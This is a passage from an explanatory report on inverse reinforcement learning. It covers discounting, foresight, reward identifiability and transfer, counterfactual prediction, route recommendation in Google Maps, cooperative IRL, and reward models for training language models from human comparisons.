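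All of this assumes that the agent discounts by the same factor at every step, which Alice does not. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024), also by Skalse and Abate, extends the theory to hyperbolic and other discounting. Besides the Naive and Sophisticated agents, it adds a "resolute" agent, which makes a plan at the start and keeps to it. Skalse and Abate prove that policies of all three types exist for any task that ends. They also define a softmax version of each type and analyse what its behaviour reveals about the reward.

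The detour shows why the reward can remain ambiguous even when the observer knows exactly how the agent discounts. Suppose the agent discounts by 1/(1 + d). Adding 50 to the step from A to B and subtracting 100 from the step from B to C leaves the discounted total at A unchanged, since 50 − 100/2 = 0, so the agent behaves as before. But the undiscounted total for the detour has fallen by 50. If the agent really cares about that total, as Evans and colleagues assumed for Alice, the observer can't tell from its behaviour here whether the detour is good for it. Skalse and Abate leave open how much harm assuming the wrong discount function does for such agents.

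### Foresight that varies with the situation

People also differ from the standard models in how far ahead they look. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) builds this into adversarial IRL, the method Lee and colleagues used on the readers of serial fiction. Standard adversarial IRL assumes a person takes all future reward into account. The new method learns several policies that share one reward. Each policy adds up the reward over a fixed number of steps, called its depth, and uses a learned estimate for everything beyond. A separate network weights the policies according to the current situation, so the modelled person can look further ahead on an open road than in front of a car, or the reverse.

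Kim and colleagues used simulator recordings of 52 people crossing roads and 47 overtaking cars. The depths were 2, 3, 5 and 10 steps for the pedestrians and ranged from 2.4 to 4.8 seconds for the drivers. To test the method, they held back 8 of the 40 street maps and 4 of the 22 traffic scenarios, and measured how often each model's most probable action matched the person's.

| Model | Pedestrians | Drivers |
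| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard adversarial IRL | 54.9% | 62.9% |
| A single depth | 61.0% | 65.4% |
| Mixture of depths, fixed within each episode | 61.7% | 67.5% |
| Mixture of depths that varies with the situation | 64.7% | 71.8% |
| Behavioural cloning | 68.9% | 79.4% |
| Rule of thumb based on time to collision | 48.5% | 79.4% |

For the pedestrians, most of the improvement over standard adversarial IRL came from limiting the depth, and letting the depth vary with the situation added 3 percentage points. For the drivers, varying the depth added about 4 points, nearly half of the total gain. Behavioural cloning, which infers no reward, predicted the pedestrians best and tied with the rule of thumb on the drivers.

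The new method predicted behaviour better but inferred almost the same reward. Its rewards correlated with those from standard adversarial IRL at about 0.75 for pedestrians and 0.86 for drivers, not far below the correlation between two training runs of the same method (0.80 to 0.88). The wrong assumption about foresight may therefore have had little effect on the inferred reward, or both methods may share some other error. The inferred reward did reflect more than how often people took each action, since it favoured walking forward over standing still in all ten types of situation that Kim and colleagues compared, although people stood still more often in six of them.

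Kim and colleagues also looked for signs that the inferred depths reflect something real about the participants. Depth varied less in more anxious pedestrians (a correlation of −0.30), but after adjusting for their task scores, the correlation weakened to −0.23 and could easily have arisen by chance. More impulsive drivers changed their depth more when a car was close ahead, with a correlation of 0.42 after the same adjustment. However, estimates of how much each driver's depth changed were only weakly consistent across training runs. Stronger evidence would come from putting the same people under time pressure, as Kim and colleagues suggest, and checking whether their inferred depth falls.

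### Accurate predictions from the wrong values

A model can also predict people's behavior well and be completely wrong about what they value. Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who does a boring task for 99 days to reach an important goal on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boring tasks predicts 99% of the days correctly. A model that includes the goal should get all 100 right, but if it is slightly wrong about how the work leads to the goal, it may well score below 99%. A researcher who picks the model with the best predictions would pick the wrong values.

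Finer details of behaviour, such as which boring tasks the person chooses, may not be enough for the right model to predict better than a wrong one. Steinhardt and Evans illustrate this with an example from language modelling. Linguists believe that sentences have a tree-like structure, yet models that treated them as plain strings of words predicted the next word better than models that used trees. The structure made a difference only in uncommon cases, which added little to the score. Goals that seldom show in day-to-day behaviour could likewise add little to a model's score.

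A change of circumstances reveals the mistake about the boring task. If a short cut to the goal appears, the person will take it, but a model in which she enjoys the work predicts that she will carry on. Steinhardt and Evans describe a mistake that this kind of test would not reveal. Bob, a long-term smoker, would go on smoking even if a perfectly effective treatment existed, perhaps because he denies the risks or believes he would relapse anyway. The theory that he values smoking may be false even though it correctly predicts his behaviour across a wide range of changed conditions.

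If Bob threw away his cigarettes every Sunday night, that would be evidence of a conflict, like Beth's detour around the doughnut shop. Without such signs, behaviour alone can't distinguish a man who likes smoking from one who is addicted and has given up hope. People decide between these explanations using what they know about addiction. For the commuter and the rat, a response to an intervention was better evidence than more of the same behaviour. Bob's case shows that even a complete record of such responses may not reveal what someone values.

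One possible approach Steinhardt and Evans discuss is to give more weight to choices people make after thinking carefully, taking expert advice or trying out the options. Bob's answer after a month of such reflection may be a better guide to his values than the cigarette he lights on the way home. But treating it as the better guide is a normative assumption that his record of smoking can neither confirm nor refute.

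## Using an inferred reward in changed circumstances

An engineer who only wants a working machine may still have a reason to care about the expert's real reward. Ng and Russell argued that the reward is the most "succinct, robust, and transferable" definition of a task, so a machine that has it can work out what to do when its environment changes. This argument holds only if the reward is simpler than the policy, the expert's real reward stays the same when the environment changes, and the program infers that real reward.

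### What the transfer argument assumes

A real reward is often simpler than the policy it leads to. If a rat only wants the food in one room, a single number describes what it wants, while its policy needs a direction for every junction. But an inferred reward doesn't have to be simple. The log-probability reward has a separate number for every action in every state, and just restates the policy. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) explain in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a task can transfer to new dynamics once the observer has identified the reward of each state and action.

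We can also reasonably expect the real reward to stay fixed if the analyst records it by outcome rather than by action. Roadworks don't change how much the commuter hates jams. But if the analyst records her rewards by action, taking the motorway has an expected penalty of 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 10 = 3.6 on an ordinary evening and 4.4 during the roadworks. The "reward for taking the motorway" has then changed even though her tastes are the same.

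The weakest assumption is that the inferred reward is the real one, because a reward can fit the observed behavior well without being the real one. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017) gives an example with three states, which we can picture as a hub and two stations, A and B. From the hub, a robot can go to either station, and it then has to return. The reward is 1 for returning from A and −1 for returning from B, so the best policy is to shuttle between the hub and A.

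Now suppose an IRL program infers a reward that comes in advance, with 1 for the action that leads to A, −1 for the action that leads to B, and 0 for coming back. Without discounting, every round trip has the same total as under the true reward, so the inferred reward fits the behaviour perfectly. Then someone swaps the destinations of the two actions. A robot trained on the inferred reward still chooses the first action, which now takes it to B, and its true reward is −1 on every trip. A robot that copied the old policy would do just as badly.

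### What a classifier learns from one environment

Ho and Ermon's imitation method has this weakness too. For any given apprentice, the best possible version of its classifier D, which serves as the cost, is

D(s, a) = ρ_A(s, a) / (ρ_A(s, a) + ρ_E(s, a))

where ρ_A and ρ_E are the discounted numbers of times that the apprentice and the expert take action a in state s. Both numbers depend on the dynamics of the training environment, which determine where each action leads and which actions are worth taking.

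Suppose the commuter takes the motorway on 59% of evenings and the apprentice on 80%. D is then 0.58 for the motorway and 0.33 for the back road, so the cost pushes the apprentice towards the back road until it matches her 59%. During the roadworks the commuter would take the motorway on only 41% of evenings, but a classifier trained on ordinary evenings would still push the apprentice towards 59%. Once the apprentice matches her, D is ½ everywhere, so the cost no longer pushes it towards either road.

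Adversarial IRL, the method that Fu and colleagues introduced, changes the classifier so that something useful remains at the end of training. Its classifier estimates the probability that a step came from the expert, and has the form

D = exp(f) / (exp(f) + π(a | s))

Here π is the apprentice's current policy, which is known, and f is a score that a neural network learns. The apprentice's reward is log D − log(1 − D), which simplifies to f − log π(a | s), the learned score plus a bonus for varied behaviour. When the apprentice matches the expert, D is again ½, so exp(f) equals the expert's action probability.

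So f becomes the log-probability reward. Under the softmax rule with β = 1, it equals Q(s, a) − V(s), the *advantage* of the action. The advantage includes the value of the states the action leads to, and that value was correct only for the old dynamics. Fu and colleagues call such a reward "entangled" with the environment.

### Separating the reward from the value of what comes next

To disentangle the two, adversarial IRL builds the score from separate networks, g for the reward and h for shaping:

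f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

Suppose the real reward R depends only on the state and every action has one certain outcome, T(s, a). The expert's advantage then has the same form:

Q(s, a) − V(s) = R(s) + γV(T(s, a)) − V(s)

One solution is therefore g = R and h = V. To see whether there are others, let e be the error g − R and d the error h − V. Subtracting one formula from the other gives

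e(s) − d(s) + γd(T(s, a)) = 0 for every action a

The first two terms are the same for all actions, so d must be equal in all the states that can directly follow s. Two states are linked if both can directly follow the same state. If chains of these links connect every state in the environment, d is the same number c everywhere, and e is (1 − γ)c. The network g then equals the real reward plus a constant, and the constant never affects a choice.

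This guarantee has several conditions, and Kang shows that the ambiguity can return if any one of them fails. If g may depend on the action, it can include any shaping term. If training stops short of the exact optimum, f reflects the current stage of adversarial training between the classifier and the apprentice rather than the expert's advantage.

The hub and its stations show why the links matter. The stations are linked to each other because both can follow the hub, but neither is linked to the hub. The real reward is 0 at the hub, 1 at A and −1 at B. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 9 at the hub, −9 at A and −11 at B fits the same behaviour, because the extra 9 at the hub cancels the 10 lost one step later, which is discounted to 9. Both rewards depend only on the state. If the robot can now wait wherever it is, it should wait at A and earn 1 at every step, but a robot trained on the inferred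 reward waits at the hub for ever and earns no real reward. Demonstrations from an environment where waiting was possible would have ruled this reward out, because the hub could then follow itself and would be linked to both stations.

Chance outcomes cause a different problem. Suppose the observer knows that the commuter's reward depends only on the state, but doesn't know how much she minds a clear motorway. Penalties of 2 for a clear motorway and 10 for a jam average 3.6 on ordinary evenings, and so do penalties of 1 and 14, so both pairs fit her behaviour on those evenings. But with a 30% chance of a jam, the first pair predicts that she takes the motorway on 41% of evenings and the second predicts 31%. Later versions of the method replace h(s′) with its average over the possible next states, which suits random dynamics better. Kang points out that this does not remove trade-offs like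 the one between jams and clear roads.

Fu and colleagues prove that if the real reward depends only on the state, an inferred reward must also depend only on the state to produce the right behaviour under all possible dynamics.

### A robot that loses the use of two legs

Fu and colleagues tested the method on two simulated tasks. In one, a point had to reach a goal in a small maze, and the researchers then moved the wall to block the old route and open a new one. In the other, a four-legged "ant" learned to run forwards, and they then shrank and disabled its two front legs. The experts were programs trained on a known reward. The IRL methods inferred a reward from the experts' behaviour in the original environment, then used that reward to train a new policy in the changed one. The scores are averages over five runs, measured by the known reward, and higher is better.

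| What the apprentice used | Maze with a moved wall | Ant with two disabled legs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adversarial IRL, reward depends only on the state | −8.82 | 130.3 |
| Adversarial IRL, reward may depend on the action | −31.2 | −41.4 |
| Earlier method that classifies whole runs, state-only reward | −41.8 | −43.4 |
| Earlier method that classifies whole runs, reward may depend on the action | −40.2 | −44.8 |
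| Policy copied with Ho and Ermon's method | −29.9 | −58.8 |
| The known reward itself | −8.45 | 315.5 |

Apart from the ant trained on the known reward, only the ant trained on the state-only reward from adversarial IRL moved forwards. It turned to face the way it was going and crawled on its hind legs, whereas the undamaged ant had run sideways. The copied policy had no chance to practise with the damaged body, so we can learn little from its failure about the benefits of inferring a reward. The comparison between the two versions of adversarial IRL is more informative, because both apprentices practised in the changed environment and differed only in whether the reward could depend on the action.

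In the maze, the inferred reward worked almost as well as the known reward, but the damaged ant got less than half the score that the same learning program achieved with the known reward. These scores measure only how well the apprentice performed. To check the reward directly, Fu and colleagues used small random problems with 16 states, where the state-only version recovered the true reward up to a constant and the other version learned a shaped one.

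The restriction can also reduce performance in the original environment. On a standard test with an undamaged ant, the state-only version scored 1,089, compared with 1,239 for the unrestricted version and 1,359 for Ho and Ermon's method. On the half-cheetah, another simulated runner, it scored 892, compared with 1,840 for the unrestricted version. Engineers have little reason to accept this loss if their robot will always operate in the same environment as the demonstrations.

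### Changes that every fitting reward handles alike

Most people don't need a reward that works under all dynamics. An economist usually needs to predict only the response to one particular change, such as the Danish car tax. Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021), in *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models*, call a counterfactual prediction identified if every reward that fits the data leads to the same prediction. Under the softmax rule, the rewards that fit the data differ only by shaping, so the prediction is identified exactly when the shaping still cancels after the change.

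| Change | Do all fitting rewards predict the same behaviour? | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Removing an option | Yes | Shaping still cancels along every course of action that remains |
| Adding a known amount to some rewards | Yes | The difference between any two fitting rewards is the same as before |
| Multiplying all rewards by the same number | Yes | A multiple of shaping is still shaping |
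| Changing one action's reward by a percentage | No | Only part of the shaping changes, so it no longer cancels |
| Changing the dynamics or the discount factor | Generally not | The shaping cancelled only under the old ones |

The result for removed options weakens the usual example for inferring a reward, in which a road closure makes a copied policy useless. Suppose a driver with three ways home takes the motorway on 50% of evenings, the back road on 30% and the ring road on 20%. If the motorway closes, the log-probability reward predicts that she will take the back road on 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.2) = 60% of evenings. Every other reward that fits her choices, including her real one, predicts the same. The observer can therefore predict her response to the closure from her old choice probabilities, without knowing what she values.

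van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2025), in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, extend this to longer tasks, such as treating a patient when some treatments are no longer available. They show that the log-probability reward gives both the new behaviour and the resulting change in the agent's average total reward, and they provide confidence intervals for such estimates.

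The prediction for the closed motorway is reliable only if the softmax model is right. If the driver picks the motorway on evenings when she is too tired for traffic lights, and the ring road has no traffic lights either, she will take the ring road more often than the model predicts. The prediction also depends on her having varied her route, because a driver who always takes the motorway reveals nothing about her second choice.

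Kalouptsidi and colleagues give examples of safe and unsafe uses of an inferred reward from American farming. Landowners decide whether to plant crops, and changing the use of a field has a cost. An earlier model of their decisions set some of these switching costs to zero, for lack of better information. Kalouptsidi and colleagues estimated a second version with data on resale prices, which show what the land is worth to its owners, and the data contradicted the assumption of zero costs. Both versions predict the same long-run response to a lasting change in what crops earn, but they predict opposite responses to making crops more expensive to replant, as a tax on fertiliser would.

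A simulated market shows how an inferred reward can give wrong predictions about a percentage change. If the economist assumes that firms have no fixed costs when they really do, the estimated profits are too high. The estimated cost of entering the market must then also be too high, or the model would predict that more firms enter than really do. These errors offset each other, so the model fits the data perfectly. But a subsidy that covers a given percentage of the entry cost is worth more in the model than in reality, so the model exaggerates how many firms would enter and leave.

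Assumptions about the form of the reward can make more predictions possible. Kalouptsidi and colleagues find that most published predictions about changes in a market's volatility or average level are identified with the formulas the researchers assumed for the reward, but not without them. These predictions therefore depend on the formulas being right. Welfare is harder still to predict, because all the rewards that fit the data may imply the same behavior after a change but different gains or losses for the people affected.

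### When two environments are enough for a third

Changes to the dynamics are unsafe in general, but some are safe if the data come from more than one environment. Rolland and colleagues give an exact test for this. As in Cao and colleagues' method, each environment provides |S||A| equations for the shared reward and adds |S| unknown values. Rolland and colleagues write the equations for the two observed environments as a matrix. The two policies determine the reward up to a constant exactly when the matrix's rank, the number of independent constraints it contains, is 2|S| − 1.

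For transfer, one adds the equations for the third environment, which contain |S| new unknown values. If the rank rises by exactly |S|, the new equations are only enough to determine these values, so watching an expert in the third environment would not narrow down the reward any further. Every reward that fits the first two environments then leads to the right policy in the third. If the rank rises by more, some reward that fits the first two leads to a wrong policy in the third.

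This condition is weaker than full identification. Rolland and colleagues simulated agents on a grid where the wind pushes them a step off course, with 400 combinations of position and wind direction. An observer can't learn how much an agent likes a north wind, however many experts it watches, because the agent's actions don't affect the wind. The observer also doesn't need to know, because that preference doesn't affect the agent's choices. After watching four experts in places with different winds, the researchers could train an optimal agent for any other distribution of winds. If the agent could build a windbreak, the observer would need to know how much it likes the wind, because that would then affect its choices.

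In a second example, a firm decides how much to invest while its productivity varies at random. With data from two levels of volatility, 0.02 and 0.04, the rank was 552, below the 799 needed to identify the reward. The test for transfer still succeeded for a third environment with a volatility of 0.6. When Rolland and colleagues assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of sales, capital and investment, they could identify it exactly.

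Both examples used simulated experts who followed the softmax rule, and the researchers knew the dynamics. Small errors in estimated dynamics can change the rank, so Rolland and colleagues provide a stricter identification test that leaves a margin for error.

### How much of the reward an apprentice needs

In Rolland and colleagues' test, the apprentice and the modeller need exactly the same information, because the apprentice has to act with the same probabilities as the expert would. An apprentice that only has to take the best action can do so with less information. Suppose roadworks raise the chance of a jam to 30% and the commuter's other rewards are known. The motorway is better than the back road only if her penalty for a jam is below 8.67. A self-driving car therefore needs only to determine whether the penalty is above or below 8.67, but a modeller who wants to predict her choices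 needs its value. With β = 1 and γ = 0.9, a penalty of 9 makes the motorway worse than the back road by 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and she takes the motorway on 48% of evenings. A penalty of 11 makes it worse by 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63, and she takes it on 35%.

This advantage shrinks as the range of environments grows. If the chance of a jam is q, the break-even penalty is 2 + 2/q, so it changes with the level of traffic. For any two penalties above 4, the best road differs at some level of traffic. A car that has to cope with every level of traffic therefore needs to know the penalty, much as the modeller does.

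The car can still tolerate a small error. If the real penalty is 10 and the car's estimate is 9, it takes the wrong road only when the chance of a jam is between 25% and 28.6%. Its choice is then worse than the better road by at most 0.29 in expected reward, or 0.26 after discounting. More generally, suppose the inferred reward is within ε of the real one for every state and action, apart from a constant. The error in the value of any policy is then at most ε/(1 − γ), so the best policy under the inferred reward loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ) in any environment with the same discount factor. With γ = 0.9, the loss is at most 20 times the error in the reward.

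An apprentice that must act in many unknown environments therefore needs to know nearly the whole reward, accurately enough to keep the loss acceptable to its owner. To predict what the commuter will do during the roadworks, the modeller also has to know how often she departs from the better road and whether she has heard about the roadworks. The car can choose a road knowing only the reward and the true chance of a jam.

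## Route advice, assistants and language models: uses that mix the two aims

So far in this report, the modeller who predicts the commuter's choices and the engineer who builds her car have been different people. A navigation app combines the two aims, because it infers what drivers prefer and then recommends routes to those same drivers. Household robots and chatbots can also learn from the people they are supposed to serve. In these cases, the right measure of success depends on how someone will use the inferred reward, and it is often harder to obtain than the measure researchers report.

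### Taxi drivers in Pittsburgh

In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2008), Ziebart, Maas and colleagues wanted a reward function "useful for predicting driving behavior as well as for route recommendation". They recorded the positions of 25 Yellow Cab drivers in Pittsburgh for 12 weeks, covering more than 100,000 miles. Their model treated the map's more than 300,000 road segments as states and the 900,000 possible moves between segments as actions. They divided the recordings into about 13,000 trips and discarded roughly 30% as too short, too noisy or too roundabout. They trained the model on a fifth of the remaining trips and tested it on the other 7,403.

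The reward was a weighted sum of 22 features, such as the miles driven on each type of road and the number of left turns. The model used one set of weights for all drivers, and only the destination changed from trip to trip. Following the maximum-entropy principle, it made the probability of a route proportional to the exponential of the route's total reward. The inferred reward might differ from the drivers' real one by potential-based shaping, but this would not change the predictions or the advice.

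| Model | Average share of the route predicted | Trips predicted at least 90% correctly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Maximum-margin planning, a relative of Ng and Russell's program | 75.3% | 46.6% |
| Softmax on ordinary Q-values, lowest-cost route | 77.7% | 50.8% |
| Maximum entropy | 78.8% | 53.0% |

The last two models divide probability between routes differently. Suppose three routes to the airport are equally good, and the driver first chooses between two roads, one of which later forks. The maximum-entropy model gives each route a probability of one third. Softmax on ordinary Q-values gives the road without a fork one half and each branch of the other road one quarter, because the two roads have equal Q-values at the first junction. Equal thirds make sense if the three routes are quite different, but less so if two of them differ only in which side of a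 car park they pass. Tran and colleagues describe several corrections that transport researchers use for overlapping routes.

The same team added live traffic reports, the time of day and a separate feature for every road segment, and trained on 80% of the trips. The new model predicted 61% of the remaining trips at least 90% correctly, compared with 44% for the fastest route. It also predicted 93% of turns, compared with 86% for the best model based on how often drivers had made each turn before. These tests measure prediction because the quality of a recommendation is difficult to assess, as Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) explain in *Navigate Like a Cabbie*.

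Prediction is the right test for forecasting where cabs will go. But when a student asks for directions, the cab drivers serve as experts chosen for their knowledge of the roads, and the advice should be judged by regret under the student's own reward. Ziebart and colleagues also surveyed 21 students about a familiar journey with seven possible routes. They asked about six situations, such as rush hour and fresh snow, and no more than eight students favoured the same route in any of them. Only six students chose the same route in every situation. Four commercial mapping services recommended three different routes for the same journey. A single set of weights fitted to 25 cab drivers can predict cabs fairly well and still be wrong about most of these students.

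### Google Maps

Fifteen years later, *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (Barnes et al., 2023) applied IRL to a worldwide road network of about 200 million states. It used 110 million trips for training and 10 million for testing. The largest reward function had 360 million parameters.

The reason for learning a reward instead of a policy was practical. A policy for reaching the airport doesn't help someone reach the station, so a table of policies for every destination would need about 200 million times as many numbers as a table of rewards. With a reward, the app can calculate the value for each road segment once, store it, and run a fast standard search whenever somebody asks for directions.

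Calculating the softmax probabilities of all possible routes is slow on a network this large, so Barnes and colleagues assumed that a traveller considers all routes for the next H segments and takes the single best route from there. A horizon of 10 segments gave the most accurate routes and trained 70% faster than the full maximum-entropy method. They suggest that people may plan this way, but their method's accuracy was only about 0.4% higher than that of the next-best IRL method for cars, which is weak evidence for this.

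The table gives the share of test trips for which the recommended route exactly matched the traveller's. Car trips averaged almost 100 road segments.

| Method | Cars, worldwide | Cars, nine test cities | Two-wheelers, nine test cities |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fastest route | 38.9% | 40.3% | 45.1% |
| Fastest route with hand-tuned penalties | 42.8% | 42.7% | 44.8% |
| Inferred reward | 49.6% | 50.3% | 55.6% |

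Compared with the hand-tuned penalties, exact matches rose by about 16% for cars worldwide and 24% for two-wheelers such as mopeds. The average overlap between recommended and actual car routes rose less, from 69% to 72%.

Much of the gain came from giving each road segment its own reward. In the nine cities, a neural network that used only general features, such as distance and speed limit, matched 46.3% of car trips. Adding a separate reward for each segment raised this to 50.3%. Some of these rewards correct mistakes in the map. In Nottingham, the map listed a road as private because of a gate that is never closed, and the hand-tuned penalties sent drivers on a long detour. The program gave the gated segment a large positive reward, which cancelled the penalty. In Spokane, it gave a large negative reward to a segment that the map wrongly listed as drivable. Barnes and colleagues chose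 this example because its reward was among the largest in the region.

Drivers in Nottingham presumably don't enjoy going past a gate, so the reward for doing so is false as a statement about their preferences, but it produces the right directions. An engineer would keep it, whereas an economist estimating what drivers would pay to avoid a detour would have to remove it first. Barnes and colleagues acknowledge that their program will learn some rewards that do not reflect users' true preferences.

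### Whether the matching route is good advice

An exact match shows only that the app recommended the route the traveller took, although Barnes and colleagues call their gain an improvement in "route quality", and Rawat and Rust repeat the description. Suppose a new ring road would always cost the commuter 2, compared with an average of 3.6 for the motorway, and she hasn't heard of it. An app that recommends the motorway matches her trip every evening she takes it, while one that recommends the ring road never matches her trips but would save her 0.9 × 1.6 = 1.44 an evening after discounting. Regret measured against the best possible policy includes this loss, but regret measured against her own choices does not.

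With a reward based on general features, the program might find the ring road for her, because it is fast and clear. This is less likely with a separate reward for each segment. If drivers rarely use a road because few of them know about it, the program lowers the road's reward as if they disliked it.

The data have a further problem, because Barnes and colleagues collected the trips while people were using the app's navigation, and many people follow the route on the screen. A match may therefore mean that the new program has reproduced the app's earlier advice. A traveller shows her own preferences most clearly when she departs from that advice, although she may just have missed a turn.

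Route advice can also change the traffic. A short cut that saves one driver five minutes may save no time once the app recommends it to thousands. Tran and colleagues point out that predicting such effects requires a model of how travellers delay one another as well as a model of their preferences. They also find that evidence from interventions in transport is still limited.

A better test would be to give randomly chosen travellers the new advice and the rest the old, then compare their journey times and ask which journeys they would choose again. Journey times alone would not be enough, since people also care about safety, scenery and stress. A traveller who has tried both routes has at least compared them, unlike the commuter who never heard of the ring road.

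### A robot that makes coffee for someone else

A household robot that watches someone make coffee every morning might infer that coffee has a high reward for her. If the robot adopted her reward as its own, it would try to get coffee for itself. An apprentice that matched her feature totals would likewise drink as much coffee as she does. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) use this example in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* to explain why an assistant should have the fixed objective of maximising the person's reward. Learning about the person's preferences helps it do so.

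They define the problem as a game with two players, a person and a robot. The game has states, dynamics and a discount factor like any decision process, but the next state depends on what both players do. Both receive the same reward,

R(s, a_H, a_R; θ)

where a_H is the person's action, a_R is the robot's, and θ stands for the person's preferences. She knows θ. The robot starts with a probability distribution over its possible values and updates it as it watches her. Since the two share one reward, she has a reason to teach and the robot has a reason to learn, without any extra reward for teaching or learning.

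In most games where players have private information, a player may need to track everything the others could have seen, which makes the best strategies extremely hard to compute. Here the only private information is θ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the robot can act optimally using only the current state and its belief about θ. Finding the best pair of strategies is then a partially observable decision problem with |S| × |Θ| hidden states, one for each combination of a state and a possible θ. This is still difficult, but far easier than the general case.

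The measure of success is regret under the person's reward, as in apprenticeship learning, but the robot needn't do what she does. Its abilities may be quite different from hers, and she may be bad at the task, which could be why she wants a robot.

### Teaching instead of acting as an expert

Apprenticeship learning usually assumes that the demonstrator acts as if nobody were watching. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use an example about office supplies to show that acting this way can teach a robot poorly. A woman values a paperclip at θ and a staple at 1 − θ. She makes two items while the robot watches, and the robot then makes either 90 items of one kind or 50 of each.

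Suppose θ is 0.49, so she slightly prefers staples. Acting as an expert, she makes two staples, worth 1.02 to her, rather than one of each item, worth 1.00. The robot infers that θ is below 0.5. If it initially thought all values equally likely, its average estimate is now 0.25, and it makes 90 staples, worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each instead, a robot that expects expert behaviour infers that θ is exactly 0.5 and makes 50 of each, worth 50. She loses 0.02 on her own turn but gains 4.1 on the robot's.

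With the best pair of strategies, she makes one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.45 and 0.55. At these limits, 92 items of the kind she prefers are worth as much to her as 51 of each. A researcher who tried to infer her preferences from this demonstration, without knowing that she was teaching, would conclude that she had none.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also tested teaching on a simulated robot in a grid. During the first half of each run, the person steered the robot. The robot then started from a random position and acted alone, using the reward it had inferred by maximum-entropy IRL. An expert demonstration headed for the best spot and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the rest of the grid. To find a more instructive route τ, the researchers maximised

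θ·φ(τ) − η‖φ_θ − φ(τ)‖²

Here φ(τ) is the list of feature totals along the route, and φ_θ is the list the robot would expect from someone with preferences θ. The first term is the reward collected during the demonstration. The second, weighted by η, penalizes totals that would mislead the robot. In one case, the resulting route visited both of the grid's high-reward areas.

They compared the two kinds of demonstration on 500 randomly drawn reward functions, with 3 features and with 10. The instructive routes led to lower regret and a more accurate estimate of the reward, but the measures of success agreed only weakly (Cronbach's alpha, a measure of consistency that is normally between 0 and 1, was 0.47). This fits the distinction between serving someone well and knowing her reward accurately. The robot also did best when it modelled the person as somewhat noisy. If it modelled her behaviour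 as perfect, many different rewards predicted the same route, and if it modelled her behaviour as random, it learned nothing.

### Objections to the cooperative game

The "person" in the grid experiment was a program that knew the reward and how the robot would learn. Real people may not teach so well. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that nobody can program both players to follow an agreed strategy, and they leave open how a person and a robot would arrive at compatible strategies. A mismatch can lower the reward. Suppose the woman strongly prefers staples, with θ = 0.1, but makes one of each out of habit. The robot treats this as a demonstration of her preferences and makes 50 of each, worth 50 to her, when 90 staples would have been worth 81. The researchers reply that the best pair of strategies shows what is possible and may help in training people to be better teachers.

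The game also assumes that the person knows what she wants and acts on it. A robot that watched the man who eats doughnuts against his better judgement would therefore fill his kitchen with them. A designer can give the robot a more realistic model of human mistakes, but Armstrong and Mindermann's argument still applies, because behaviour alone can't show which model is right. An assistant has an advantage over the observer at the office window, since it can ask questions and offer alternatives. If the man says he would rather not have doughnuts in the house, the robot has new evidence, but somebody still has to decide how much weight to give what he says compared with what he eats.

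The robot can only learn preferences that its designers have allowed for. If the woman wants drawing pins and every possible θ concerns only paperclips and staples, the robot will become more and more certain of a wrong answer. Allowing for more possibilities reduces this risk, but it makes the calculation harder and means the robot needs more evidence to choose among them.

Most households contain more than one person. A robot that grinds coffee at six in the morning serves one of them and wakes the others. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest extending the game to groups with competing aims, but their definition has only one θ. They also argue that a machine's objective goes wrong only because of missing information, since anyone who could describe the right reward could program it. That is true of a designer who wants to serve the user, but a company that makes money selling coffee pods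 might know the right reward and program a different one.

### Training language models from examples and comparisons

One can treat writing as a decision process in which the state is the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or part of a word), and the dynamics add that token to the text. Training a language model to predict the next token in well-written answers is then behavioural cloning. An IRL method would instead search for a reward that ranks the example answers above the model's own, then train the model to score well on it. The purpose is apprenticeship learning, so the test is the quality of the new answers.

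Example answers can be expensive, and people often find it easier to judge an answer than to write one. Rawat and Rust cite a 2017 paper by Christiano and colleagues, which points out that nobody knows what reward function would train a robot to scramble an egg. Most people can tell which of two scrambled eggs is better, though. Developers of language models use such comparisons to fit a reward model r, usually with the Bradley–Terry rule:

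P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

This is the softmax rule for two options. The developers then train the language model to maximise

E[r(answer)] − c × KL(π, π₀)

where π₀ is the model before this stage, π is the model in training, and KL measures how far the two have moved apart. The number c sets the price of moving away.

A reward fitted this way leaves out much of what a measure of welfare would need. Adding 100 to the reward of every answer to one question changes neither the predicted comparisons nor the trained model, so the reward can't show whether a good answer about chest pain helped anyone more than a good joke did. Raters also usually judge an answer when they read it, before anybody has acted on it.

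Even for a single question, the size of a reward difference reflects how consistently raters choose one answer over the other. Suppose 90% of them prefer an answer without a spelling mistake to one with it, but only 55% notice a potentially fatal error in a drug dose and prefer the answer with the correct dose. The fitted differences are log(0.9/0.1) = 2.20 for the spelling and log(0.55/0.45) = 0.20 for the dose, so the spelling counts eleven times as much.

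Training on this reward can still produce a useful model, because correct spelling and the correct dose both raise the reward. If their effects add up, an answer with both has the highest reward, so a model that can get both right learns to do so. Weighting the two wrongly does harm when the model has to give up one for the other, for example when it must choose between a fluent wrong answer and a clumsy correct one. Training also does harm when raters prefer the worse answer. Testing the reward model on new comparisons shows only how well it predicts raters' choices, so a developer who wants to know whether patients benefit has to follow the patients.

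### Inferring what a trained model was optimised for

Some researchers apply IRL to the finished model in order to discover what its training rewarded. This is reward learning, with a machine as the observed agent. In principle, a language model is an easier subject than a mouse, because an examiner with full access can read its probabilities directly. If the training described above reached its exact optimum, the result would be

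π(answer) ∝ π₀(answer) exp(r(answer)/c)
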